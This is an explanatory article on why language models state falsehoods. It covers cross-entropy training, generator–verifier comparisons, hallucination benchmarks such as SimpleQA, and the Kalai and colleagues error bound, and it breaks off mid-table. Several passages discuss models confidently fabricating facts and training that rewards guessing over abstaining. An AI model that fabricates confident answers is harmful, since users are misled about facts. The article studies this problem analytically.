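# Training objectives for text generators and text verifiers, and their effect on factual errors

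## Generators, verifiers and factual errors

Text generators are models that produce text, and text verifiers are models that judge whether a given text is correct. Generators such as ChatGPT are neural networks that developers train to give high probability to text that people wrote. Verifiers learn from texts labeled correct or incorrect. Generators sometimes state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose, and researchers have blamed their training objective, gaps in the training data, and later training that rewards guessing. Verifiers are trained directly to judge correctness, so they are an obvious candidate for catching such errors or for training generators to make fewer of them.

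### From tokens to answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses the common rule of thumb that a token averages three-quarters of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives a probability for the text as a whole:

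$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the token in position $i$ and the bar means "given". So a model that predicts one token at a time also defines a probability distribution over whole texts.

To get an answer, the software around the model draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. This is called sampling, and two samples for the same question can differ.

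The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network to give high probability to each next token in a very large body of existing text. Brunello puts the pretraining data of common small open models at roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens, most of it scraped from the web. All of Wikipedia would supply about 6 billion, and nobody can check the rest fact by fact. Post-training is all later training, such as fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

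In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the true date is in autumn. Leap years aside, such a question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, all in the same form and equally good English, and the right date can't be worked out from a person's name. A model with no information about the person could do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365, and a date sampled from that distribution would be wrong 99.7 percent of the time.

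Such a model would nonetheless be well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives would match how often things turn out to be true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a journal article that develops the same theory. When the forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it should rain about 70 percent of the time. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots' calibration by asking them to state their confidence as a percentage. They also asked the same question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with how often that answer was correct.

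The uninformed model does have a better option than naming a date, which is abstention: answering "I don't know" or declining to answer.

### One network, two jobs

"Generator" and "verifier" describe what a model is doing, and one network can do both. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compares the questions "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?" To answer the first, the network has to generate the right sequence of tokens from its whole vocabulary, and it can go wrong at each step. The second is a verification task, which usually only requires choosing between two tokens, yes and no.

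A generator makes a factual error if it gives "London" as the capital of France. A verifier can make two kinds of error: accepting a wrong text, such as "The capital of France is London" (a false acceptance), or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). How often it makes each error depends on the texts it is given. As Davidson and colleagues point out, "Banana" is far easier for a verifier to reject as the French capital than "London".

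A verifier's accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong candidates. A verifier that rejects all 365 possible birthdays for one person makes only one mistake, so its accuracy is 99.7 percent even though it is useless. Davidson and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on right candidates with the accuracy on wrong ones and gives this verifier 50 percent. Whether real models are better at judging facts than at producing them (the generation–verification gap) is an empirical question, though the idea that judging should be easier long predates chatbots.

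### Generative and discriminative models

A spam filter can be built as a generative or a discriminative classifier. A generative classifier learns how probable a given message is among spam, how probable it is among ordinary mail, and how common spam is overall. Bayes' rule then converts these figures into the probability that the message is spam. This classifier is called generative because it models the whole distribution of the data, which is the joint probability $p(x, y)$ of a message $x$ and its label $y$. A discriminative classifier learns only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label given the message, or just the boundary between spam and ordinary mail.

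A discriminative classifier usually has less to learn than a generative one. If people mention lunch equally often in spam and in ordinary mail, a discriminative classifier can ignore lunch, while a generative one has to model how people write about it. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik therefore advised people to solve the classification problem directly and "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step", as quoted in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001).

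Ng and Jordan tested the advice on a matched pair of methods. Naive Bayes, the generative method, estimates how often each input feature occurs in each class and treats the features as independent. Logistic regression, the discriminative method, fits a weight to each feature to separate the classes and doesn't assume independence. Ng and Jordan proved that with unlimited data, logistic regression ends up with an error no higher than that of naive Bayes. But naive Bayes may get close to its final error much sooner, after a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while logistic regression needs a number that grows in proportion to the number of features. Naive Bayes can therefore be more accurate when there is little data.

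This does not establish a general law. Xue and Titterington (2008) cautioned against extending a comparison of these particular methods to all generative and discriminative classifiers, and *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) objects that the original analysis has logistic regression directly minimise its number of mistakes, which is impractical. However, Long, Servedio and Simon (2007) showed in *Discriminative Learning can Succeed where Generative Learning Fails* that the gap can be absolute. They constructed a learning problem that a discriminative algorithm can solve but no generative algorithm can, where "generative" means estimating a separate probability model for each class. Their result doesn't show that such a gap is common.

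The analogy with text models is also looser than the shared terms suggest, because the training data differ. Ng and Jordan gave both methods the same labelled examples, whereas a generator in pretraining sees text without correctness labels and a verifier sees labelled text. Any difference in their behaviour may therefore come from the data as much as from the objective.

A verifier that correctly judges all 365 possible dates for a person's birthday must contain the same fact that a generator needs, even though each yes-or-no judgment is a smaller decision than choosing among 365 dates. The verifier's advantage is that it can make better use of partial information. A verifier that has learned only that someone was born in autumn can reject about three-quarters of the wrong dates without ever rejecting the right one. A generator with the same information, guessing among some 91 autumn days,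 will still be wrong about 99 times in 100.

### What counts as a factual error

A factual error is a plausible but false statement made by a model. It is usually called a "hallucination", and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, defines that word in nearly the same terms. Research papers define it much less consistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited text-based papers that had the word in their titles and appeared at five major venues between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 percent of them defined it as a confident or plausible error.

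Much of the confusion comes from mixing up two standards. Brunello separates factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with a document that the user or a search tool has supplied. In one of his examples, the document gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet) and the model answers 1,083 metres, which fails both standards. An answer can also meet one standard and fail the other. If a supplied biography misprints its subject's birthday, a model that repeats the misprint is faithful but not factual, and the reverse is true of a model that gives the correct date from its training.

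Faithfulness is easier to check, because the checker needs only the document. *HAD* (2025), a work on detecting hallucinations, defines contradiction with the input as an error that can be refuted from the input alone. A looser failure is a statement that the document neither supports nor contradicts. Brunello gives the example of a model that reads a sentence about the colours of apples and replies that all apples are delicious. A study that counts such statements measures lack of support, and some of them will be true. The technical labels are inconsistent. Brunello uses "extrinsic" for statements that can't be verified from the source, while the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues uses it for statements that contradict the training data or external reality.

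A model may make an error about the world because it lacks the fact, or because it holds the fact but misstates it. An outside observer can't look up what a network has stored, so Kim and colleagues propose a behavioural test. They rephrase the question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they treat the fact as accessible and the error as a misstatement. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, they treat the fact as absent or out of reach. They found that about ten rephrasings were enough for stable labels.

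The test suits birthdays better than yes-or-no questions. Ten independent random guesses at a birthday have about a 3 percent chance of including the right date. Ten random guesses at a yes-or-no question will almost certainly include the right answer, so the test would misclassify a missing fact as a misstated one. The distinction matters for the remedy, since Kim and colleagues found that existing methods corrected misstated facts far more readily than missing ones.

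### Counting errors in short answers

The simplest way to count factual errors is to ask questions with one short answer. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, and gave each reply one of three grades. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer without contradicting it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, and not attempted if it neither contains nor contradicts it.

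Models can decline to answer, so an "error rate" depends on which questions are included in the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test with 6,000 questions, defines its "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. The table applies three denominators to results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024 for two models from that year. In those results, GPT-4o got 38.2 percent of the questions right and declined 1 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9 percent right and declined 35 percent.

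| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 61% | 36% |
| questions attempted | 61% | 56% |
| questions not answered correctly (the rate of Jackson and colleagues) | 98% | 51% |

The two models' results are nearly equal in some rows and very different in others. GPT-4o ranks higher when only the share of correct answers counts, as on many leaderboards.

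The boundaries between grades are also unclear. Suppose the right answer is 4 October and a model replies "in October". Wei and colleagues would grade this as not attempted, since it gives only part of the answer and contradicts nothing. Jackson and colleagues have a fourth grade, partially correct, for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a recent paper that still uses the three grades, lists "incomplete" under incorrect and "too vague" under not attempted, so the reply could receive either grade. Papers also classify hedged answers differently. Wei and colleagues would grade "I'm not sure, but maybe 3 July" as incorrect, because they count a contradiction even when the model hedges it. Kim and colleagues would classify it as expressed uncertainty rather than a hallucination.

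A language model usually grades each reply by comparing it with the reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two. The reference answers were a slightly bigger concern. After a third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions from scratch, Wei and colleagues estimated that around 3 percent of the questions were faulty.

### Counting errors in long answers

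A biography of several paragraphs may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so the standard method splits an answer into single claims and checks each one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the procedure. One model, the decomposer, takes a sentence such as "She was born on 4 October in Leeds and trained as a chemist" and turns it into separate claims about the date, the place and the training. Each claim has to follow from the original sentence and make sense alone, so a name replaces "she". A verifier then compares each claim with retrieved evidence and labels it supported or not supported. The overall score is commonly the share of claims that are supported.

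Splitting answers into claims seems to be the more dependable step. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misstated the original answer, and three claims were missing. The error rate is low, though the sample is small and comes from one system.

Deciding which claims to count is harder. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) traces how the main tools have handled this. FActScore, from 2023, extracts every statement that contains a single piece of information. SAFE, from 2024, rewrites vague references and drops claims it classifies as irrelevant. It then runs web searches for each remaining fact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes. Critics found that SAFE's relevance filter also removed many verifiable claims. They built VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable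 claims and so leaves out matters of taste. Two of these tools can therefore report different error rates for the same biography.

"Not supported" is also a wider category than "false". If a person's birthday is not in the evidence, a true date counts against the model just as a false one does. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes these cases during labelling with four labels (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual), but only the first counts as support.

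The judge in all these tools is a verifier, so its mistakes affect the measured error rate. Suppose 10 percent of a generator's claims are false, and the verifier passes 20 percent of the false claims and rejects 5 percent of the true ones. Out of every 100 claims, it would reject 8 false ones and an average of 4.5 true ones, for a measured error rate of 12.5 percent. More than a third of the claims counted as errors would be true.

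## What next-token training rewards

In pretraining, developers adjust a model to reduce its loss, a single number that scores its predictions. For language models the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a low loss can still produce falsehoods, and how often it does depends on what the training text contains and how much of it the model has learned.

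### The loss, token by token

Maximum likelihood, the idea behind cross-entropy, is older than neural networks. It means choosing the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains it with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 throws. If heads has probability $p$, the chance of that outcome is $1140\,p^{17}(1-p)^3$, which is largest at $p = 0.85$, so that is the maximum likelihood estimate. Hanada stresses that many people find this method natural, but that no theorem proves it right.

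In pretraining, the tokens of the training text take the place of the throws, and the network's weights take the place of $p$. Taking logarithms turns a product of billions of probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign makes smaller numbers better:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log q_\theta(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $q_\theta$ for the model's probability and $N$ for the number of tokens. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, derives the same expression another way, without the division by $N$. He measures how far the model's distribution is from one representing the written text, which gives probability 1 to the actual next token and 0 to every other token. Only the term $-\log q_\theta$ of the written token remains. So the written token is the only target at each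 position, and a true alternative wording counts as a miss just as a false one does.

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token's loss is 0 if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 nats if it gave it 0.5, and 4.61 nats if it gave it 0.01. The table applies this to "Ada Moss was born on 4 October", starting after the name and using illustrative probabilities. It compares a model that has learned nothing about Moss, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, with one that has learned her birthday.

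| Next token | Probability, uninformed model | Loss | Probability, informed model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| born | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| on | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 3.42 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| October | 0.083 | 2.48 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| full stop | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 10.43 | | 4.59 |

The uninformed model loses 5.90 nats (ln 365) on the date and 4.53 nats on wording and punctuation. Cross-entropy adds the two, so a better guess at the phrasing can offset a worse guess at the fact.

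The loss is calculated from the model's predictions and the text, so it can favour true statements only to the extent that the text is true. Suppose Moss's real birthday is 14 October and the page misprints it. Every number in the table would stay the same, and a model that had learned the real date from a better source would have a higher loss on this sentence than one that had learned the misprint.

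### The cost of "I don't know"

Suppose that in some corpus the words "X was born on" always come before a date, and that a model has no information about the people named. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the date is 5.90 nats. This loss comes from not knowing the date, and no other policy gives an uninformed model a lower loss on average. If the model instead puts half its probability on "a date I do not know" and spreads the other half evenly over the dates, each date gets 1/730 instead of 1/365. The loss is then higher by $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats per sentence, whatever date the text gives.

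The penalty depends on the corpus. If 2 percent of such sentences said that the date was unknown, the uninformed model would do best to give that continuation a probability of 2 percent. But those sentences record what their writers didn't know. A biographer writes "date unknown" about a medieval monk because no record survives. Ada Moss's date is on file, so the corpus gives it, and a model would gain nothing by abstaining on her even if it could tell which birthdays it had learned.

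The even spread of probability across dates is well calibrated, so the false statement appears only when the software samples a date and prints it in a sentence without its probability.

### Leaving out real text and adding false text

Let $p$ be the distribution of texts that people write and $q$ the model's distribution. The cross-entropy of the model on whole texts splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

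The entropy measures how unpredictable human writing is. Training can lower only the second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$, known as forward KL. Each term is weighted by $p(x)$, so the sum covers only texts that people write. If the model gives probability zero to one of these texts, the divergence is infinite. A text that nobody would write adds nothing to the sum, so giving it probability matters only because it leaves less for real texts.

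Reverse KL swaps $p$ and $q$, giving $\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$. It weights each text by how often the model produces it, so it is infinite when the model can produce something that people never write, but can stay finite when the model never produces something that people do write. Suppose people write two texts, A and B, equally often. One model produces only A. Another produces A and B 45 percent of the time each, and a fabrication, C, the remaining 10 percent. The last row gives total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to the same set of texts.

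| Measure | Model that leaves out B | Model that adds C |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.11 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Real models never give a text exactly zero probability, but the imbalance remains. A model that gave A a probability of 99.9 percent and B 0.1 percent would have a forward KL of 2.76, about 26 times that of the model that fabricates a tenth of its output.

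Developers can't simply switch to reverse KL, because computing it requires $p(x)$ for each text the model produces, and a corpus supplies examples of human writing without their probabilities. Reverse KL also doesn't measure truth. It wouldn't penalise a popular misconception, which has a high $p(x)$, but it would penalise "a date I do not know" if nobody in the corpus wrote those words. Penalising text for being false requires someone to label it as false, and developers train verifiers on such labels.

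In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) ran an early test of whether the loss itself causes problems. They studied a model that writes headlines for news articles, and first read 300 human-written headlines from its training data. Of these, 35 percent contained something that the supplied text did not, such as the word "Thursday". These unsupported headlines had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text. A model can reduce the loss on the unsupported headlines only by learning to add such details, and it can't tell from the text which ones would be right.

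Kang and Hashimoto's remedy, loss truncation, trains on all the data at first and then ignores the examples with the highest loss, which were the top 60 percent in this case. They showed that the loss on the remaining examples puts an upper limit on total variation, a measure that limits how much any one odd example can matter. Samples from the resulting model scored 0.70 for quality, up from 0.58 with ordinary training, but their diversity score fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

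Crowd workers also rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Headlines from the truncated model scored 3.79, human headlines 3.63 and plain samples from the ordinary model 2.96. But the truncated model's headlines were also filtered, since the system drew many and kept one from the tenth with the lowest loss. The closest comparison is with beam search, which looks for high-probability text from the ordinary model and scored 3.51. The gain of 0.28 over beam search is a better guide to the effect of truncation than the 0.83 over plain sampling, although it still doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss. The ratings also measure faithfulness to the article, not factuality.

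### Plausibility and truth

Critics often sum up this objective as "trained for plausibility, not truth". The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater gave the idea its best-known form in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They use the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter doesn't care what is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. They call a statement soft bullshit if its producer is indifferent to truth, and hard bullshit if the producer also means to mislead people about its aims. They are confident that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and argue more tentatively that it is hard bullshit, which would require the program to have something like intentions. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American, they object to the word "hallucination"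 because it suggests a failed attempt at seeing, whereas ChatGPT "never tries to represent the world".

The mathematics above is the best support for this view. The same computation produces a model's correct answers and its fabrications, and the training loss treated true and false sentences alike. On this view, a correct answer is a by-product of people having written mostly true things about the subject. Better prediction would make the text more convincing, but there would be no general reason to expect it to become more accurate.

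Cross-entropy has no term for truth or for grammar, yet models trained on it learn grammar because it helps them predict the next token. So the missing term for truth doesn't by itself show that training fails to reward truth. That depends on how much truth helps prediction. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes a more empirical approach than philosophers have, and proposes a "Bullshit Index" that measures a model's indifference to truth.

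If every text in $p$ is true and the model matches $p$ exactly, it gives false texts zero probability. Matching $p$ also minimizes cross-entropy, so the objective doesn't require falsehoods. Falsehoods arise when the model fails to match $p$, because of missing information or limited capacity, or when $p$ itself contains them. A mismatch with $p$ is hard to avoid, and under certain assumptions it leads to a lower bound on the error rate of well-calibrated models.

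### How far truth helps prediction

Knowing facts helps a model predict text. A model that knows Moss's birthday, for example, lowers its loss by almost 6 nats whenever her biography comes up. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe a less obvious benefit in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones, a model can predict better by tracking which kind of text it is reading. After "the moon landing was a hoax", for instance, "the Earth is flat" becomes more likely.

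They worked out the size of the benefit for an artificial corpus in which each text states two facts. With probability $\rho$ both are right, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first statement and adjust its confidence in the second. When there are very many possible wrong answers, this lowers the loss on the second fact by the binary entropy of $\rho$:

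$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

The saving is largest, 0.69 nats, when half the texts are false, and shrinks to 0.06 nats when 99 percent are true. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on such data. Even when 99 percent of the texts were true, the models first memorised the facts and later developed internal states from which a simple classifier could separate true texts from false ones. The models learned to represent truth although the loss had no term for it, but "true" here means only "agrees with the most common answer in the training text".

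Their evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. In a corpus of news articles, annotators marked 2.09 percent of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place is labeled "false". The figures therefore show that denials cluster within articles, but they don't show whether mistakes do.

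A harder test is to train a model on right and wrong answers in equal numbers and see whether it assigns more probability to the right ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, did this with 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another they came from a single false rule for each type of problem, applied consistently. He then divided the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and every error his generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50 percent.

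With random errors, the largest of four models, at 86 million parameters, scored 59.0 percent. The smaller ones scored below 50, partly because they assigned some probability to wrong answers that had never appeared. With the consistent false rules, scores ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 percent, and from 46.7 to 49.3 percent when the comparison was limited to solutions of equal length. So the models showed a modest preference for truth when errors were random, but none when errors followed a rule.

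The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong one, and on that test the same 86-million-parameter model picked the right answer 87.4 percent of the time. Krestnikov points out that a model with no preference can also do well on this test, because it spreads half its probability over many possible errors, which makes each one less likely than the correct answer. His own result is limited too, because it comes from a single-author preprint about small models and mostly about mathematics, and because the model did favor the correct answer over one consistent false rule of a different design, with the correct answer getting 55.6 percent.

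Many human falsehoods are consistent. People repeat the same misconceptions in nearly the same words, so a good predictor should learn them. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested this in 2021 with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief or misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The models are now outdated, and the figures overstate GPT-3's error rate in ordinary use because many of the questions were selected for being ones it tended to get wrong. The result still shows that better prediction can make a model less accurate where its training text is wrong. Krestnikov describes his consistent-rule experiment as a controlled form of the same observation.

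### Whether errors compound

A separate criticism concerns the way models produce text, one token at a time. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that if each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1 percent, a 100-token answer would be right 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer would almost never be right.

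A related worry is exposure bias. During pretraining, the model always predicts the next token of human-written text, a procedure called teacher forcing. When it answers a question, it continues text it produced itself. One error can leave it with text unlike anything in its training, where its predictions may be worse, making another error more likely. Krishnamurthy describes hallucination as this kind of drift during generation into fluent but unsupported text.

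LeCun's formula assumes that every token is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that an answer never recovers from one. None of these assumptions holds in general. In the sentence about Moss, all the factual risk lies in the two tokens of the date, and ten more words of routine phrasing would hardly change it. A model can also write a wrong step and then correct it. Under the formula, a model whose 10,000-token answers are right 90% of the time can make only one fatal error in about 95,000 tokens. A model that gets long derivations right must therefore either be extraordinarily reliable at each step or be able to recover from errors.

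The formula also doesn't explain many errors. A wrong birthday, for example, is wrong from its first or second token, so compounding can't be the cause. SimpleQA's answers are only a few words long, which leaves little room for compounding, yet GPT-4o got most of them wrong.

There is a more careful way to put a limit on compounding. The forward KL of a whole text is the sum of the average excess losses at each token, where "excess" means the loss above that of a perfect predictor. Pinsker's inequality, which Kang and Hashimoto use to relate log loss to total variation, then gives

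$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\varepsilon}$$

for texts of $n$ tokens with an average excess loss of $\varepsilon$ nats per token. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and $n$ is 100, the limit is 0.07. The model's texts would contain a factual error at most 7 percentage points more often than the human texts do, and this already allows for any trouble that arises when the model continues its own output. Generating one token at a time is therefore harmless for a model that predicts well enough. The guarantee weakens as texts get longer and disappears once $n\varepsilon$ reaches 2. A single unknown birthday, with an excess of 5.9 nats, is enough to exceed that.

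A false statement sometimes leads a model to generate more of them. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a false statement at the start of a text biased the later predictions of pretrained models. Their theory implies this result, because a model that has learned that false statements tend to occur together becomes more likely to produce others after its own first error. Zhang and colleagues (2023) described a similar "snowballing", in which a model asked to justify a false claim made further false claims. This effect makes a long answer worse after the first error but doesn't explain why that error occurred.

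### When fabrication appears in training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how such errors develop. In their default setup, they trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The wording varied between biographies, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising sentences. Their baseline was the loss of an ideal model that knew how common each birthplace or employer was but nothing about any individual.

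The model learned in three phases. First, it quickly picked up the overall frequencies and matched the baseline. Its performance then plateaued while the network developed the internal connections needed to link names to facts. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, the model began to learn about individuals.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. Shortly after the plateau, as the model learned facts about the people in the training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline. It had started to give confident wrong answers about them, and would have done better using the overall frequencies it had learned earlier.

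The model's overconfidence about people outside the corpus came from how the network generalised beyond its data. More cautious predictions about them would have had a lower cross-entropy loss, but training measured the loss only on people in the corpus, so nothing corrected the overconfidence. The even guess over 365 birthdays is a different fault, because it is the best an uninformed model can do under cross-entropy.

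The model was still less confident about people it had not seen in training than about those it had, so its probabilities gave some indication of when it was fabricating. Zucchet and colleagues call this part of their work a preliminary exploration, and they suggest that the gap might narrow in a network that has to store facts about more people. It was difficult to add new people later by fine-tuning, because the model lost much of its accuracy on the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies only partly prevented this loss.

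### Changing the data and keeping the loss

If the corpus determines what next-token training rewards, a different corpus should produce different behaviour under the same loss. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company Pleias and several universities, comes close to testing this. It presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. For each passage, one model wrote questions and another wrote reasoning and an answer based on the passage. About 20 percent of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns always to answer. The models trained on SYNTH had no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

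To measure factual precision, the researchers asked each model for information on the subjects of 500 Wikipedia articles and had another model check each claim in the answers against the relevant article. Precision is the share of claims that the article supported, out of those it either supported or contradicted. The SYNTH model with about 600 million parameters scored 79.3 percent. Qwen3-0.6B, a web-trained model of about the same size, scored 65.7 percent, and Phi-4-mini, which is six times larger, scored 77.4 percent. The researchers claim the highest precision in every size class, but the largest SYNTH model, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token, scored 81.7 percent, below its two web-trained rivals at 82.6 and 82.9 percent.

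All 500 subjects came from the articles used to build SYNTH, which gave its models an advantage. When the largest one was tested on 600 articles outside that set, its precision fell from 82 to 62 percent and its abstention rate rose from 20 to 67 percent. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, abstained on only 7 percent of the same subjects and kept a precision of 81 percent, presumably because its training data had covered more of them.

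The rise in abstention is the most relevant result here because it shows that a model can learn to decline questions about unfamiliar subjects from next-token training alone, when the text contains examples of declining. The precision figures are harder to interpret, because Qwen and Phi differ from the SYNTH models in architecture and later training as well as in data. The researchers did train two otherwise identical 600-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs, and the SYNTH model beat both by 11 to 17 points on general benchmarks, but they left these two out of the comparison of factual precision. The models that wrote SYNTH were also trained using a frontier model's output, so some of the abstention may come from that model's post-training. When the largest SYNTH model did attempt an answer about an unfamiliar subject, 38 percent of its checkable claims were false.

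## Why a well-fitted generator still states falsehoods

No finite corpus contains enough information for a generator to match the distribution of true text exactly, so a real model has to assign some probability to texts it has not seen, even though the corpus doesn't establish which of them are true. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on such a model's error rate by comparing generation with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

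### Using a generator as a classifier

The theorem concerns a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts ($V$) and errors ($E$). A text with even one falsehood counts as an error. As before, $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $q$ is the model's distribution. Kalai and colleagues assume that $p$ never produces an error, so the model can't be copying its falsehoods from the corpus. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that $q$ assigns to texts in $E$.

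The comparison task is a test with two halves. One half consists of texts from $p$, which are all valid. The other half consists of errors picked from $E$ at random, each with the same chance. Any generator can take this test without further training. To use it as a classifier, one computes the probability $q(x)$ that it gives to each text, accepts the text if this is above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. The threshold is the probability that each error would have if a model spread its whole output evenly over the errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of the test that this classifier gets wrong, then for any generator

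$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday it is 1/364. The last term is $\delta = |q(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts that the classifier accepts. It is the difference between how often the model produces such texts and how often people write them, so it roughly measures miscalibration.

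The proof deals separately with wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid texts. Half the test consists of errors, all weighted equally, so each wrongly accepted error adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the classifier's error rate. The classifier accepts a text only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so each of these errors adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate.

For the valid texts, let $B$ be the set of all texts that the classifier rejects. Every text from $p$ is valid, so wrongly rejected texts make up $p(B)/2$ of the test and contribute $p(B)$ to twice the classifier's error rate. The model's probability of producing a text in $B$ differs from $p(B)$ by at most $\delta$. At most $|V|$ texts in $B$ are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this output. The rest, at least $p(B) - \delta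 - |V|/|E|$, must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Suppose Ada Moss's birthday is missing from the corpus, and the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There is one valid text and there are 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364 and the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the errors but wrong about the true date, so it fails half the test. Because it accepts nothing, $\delta$ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} = 363/364$, and the actual rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.73 percent.

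The table compares this model with three others, for a corpus whose texts always give a date. "I don't know" is added as a second valid text. "None" means the formula gives a negative number.

| Model | Classifier error | δ | Lower limit on error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
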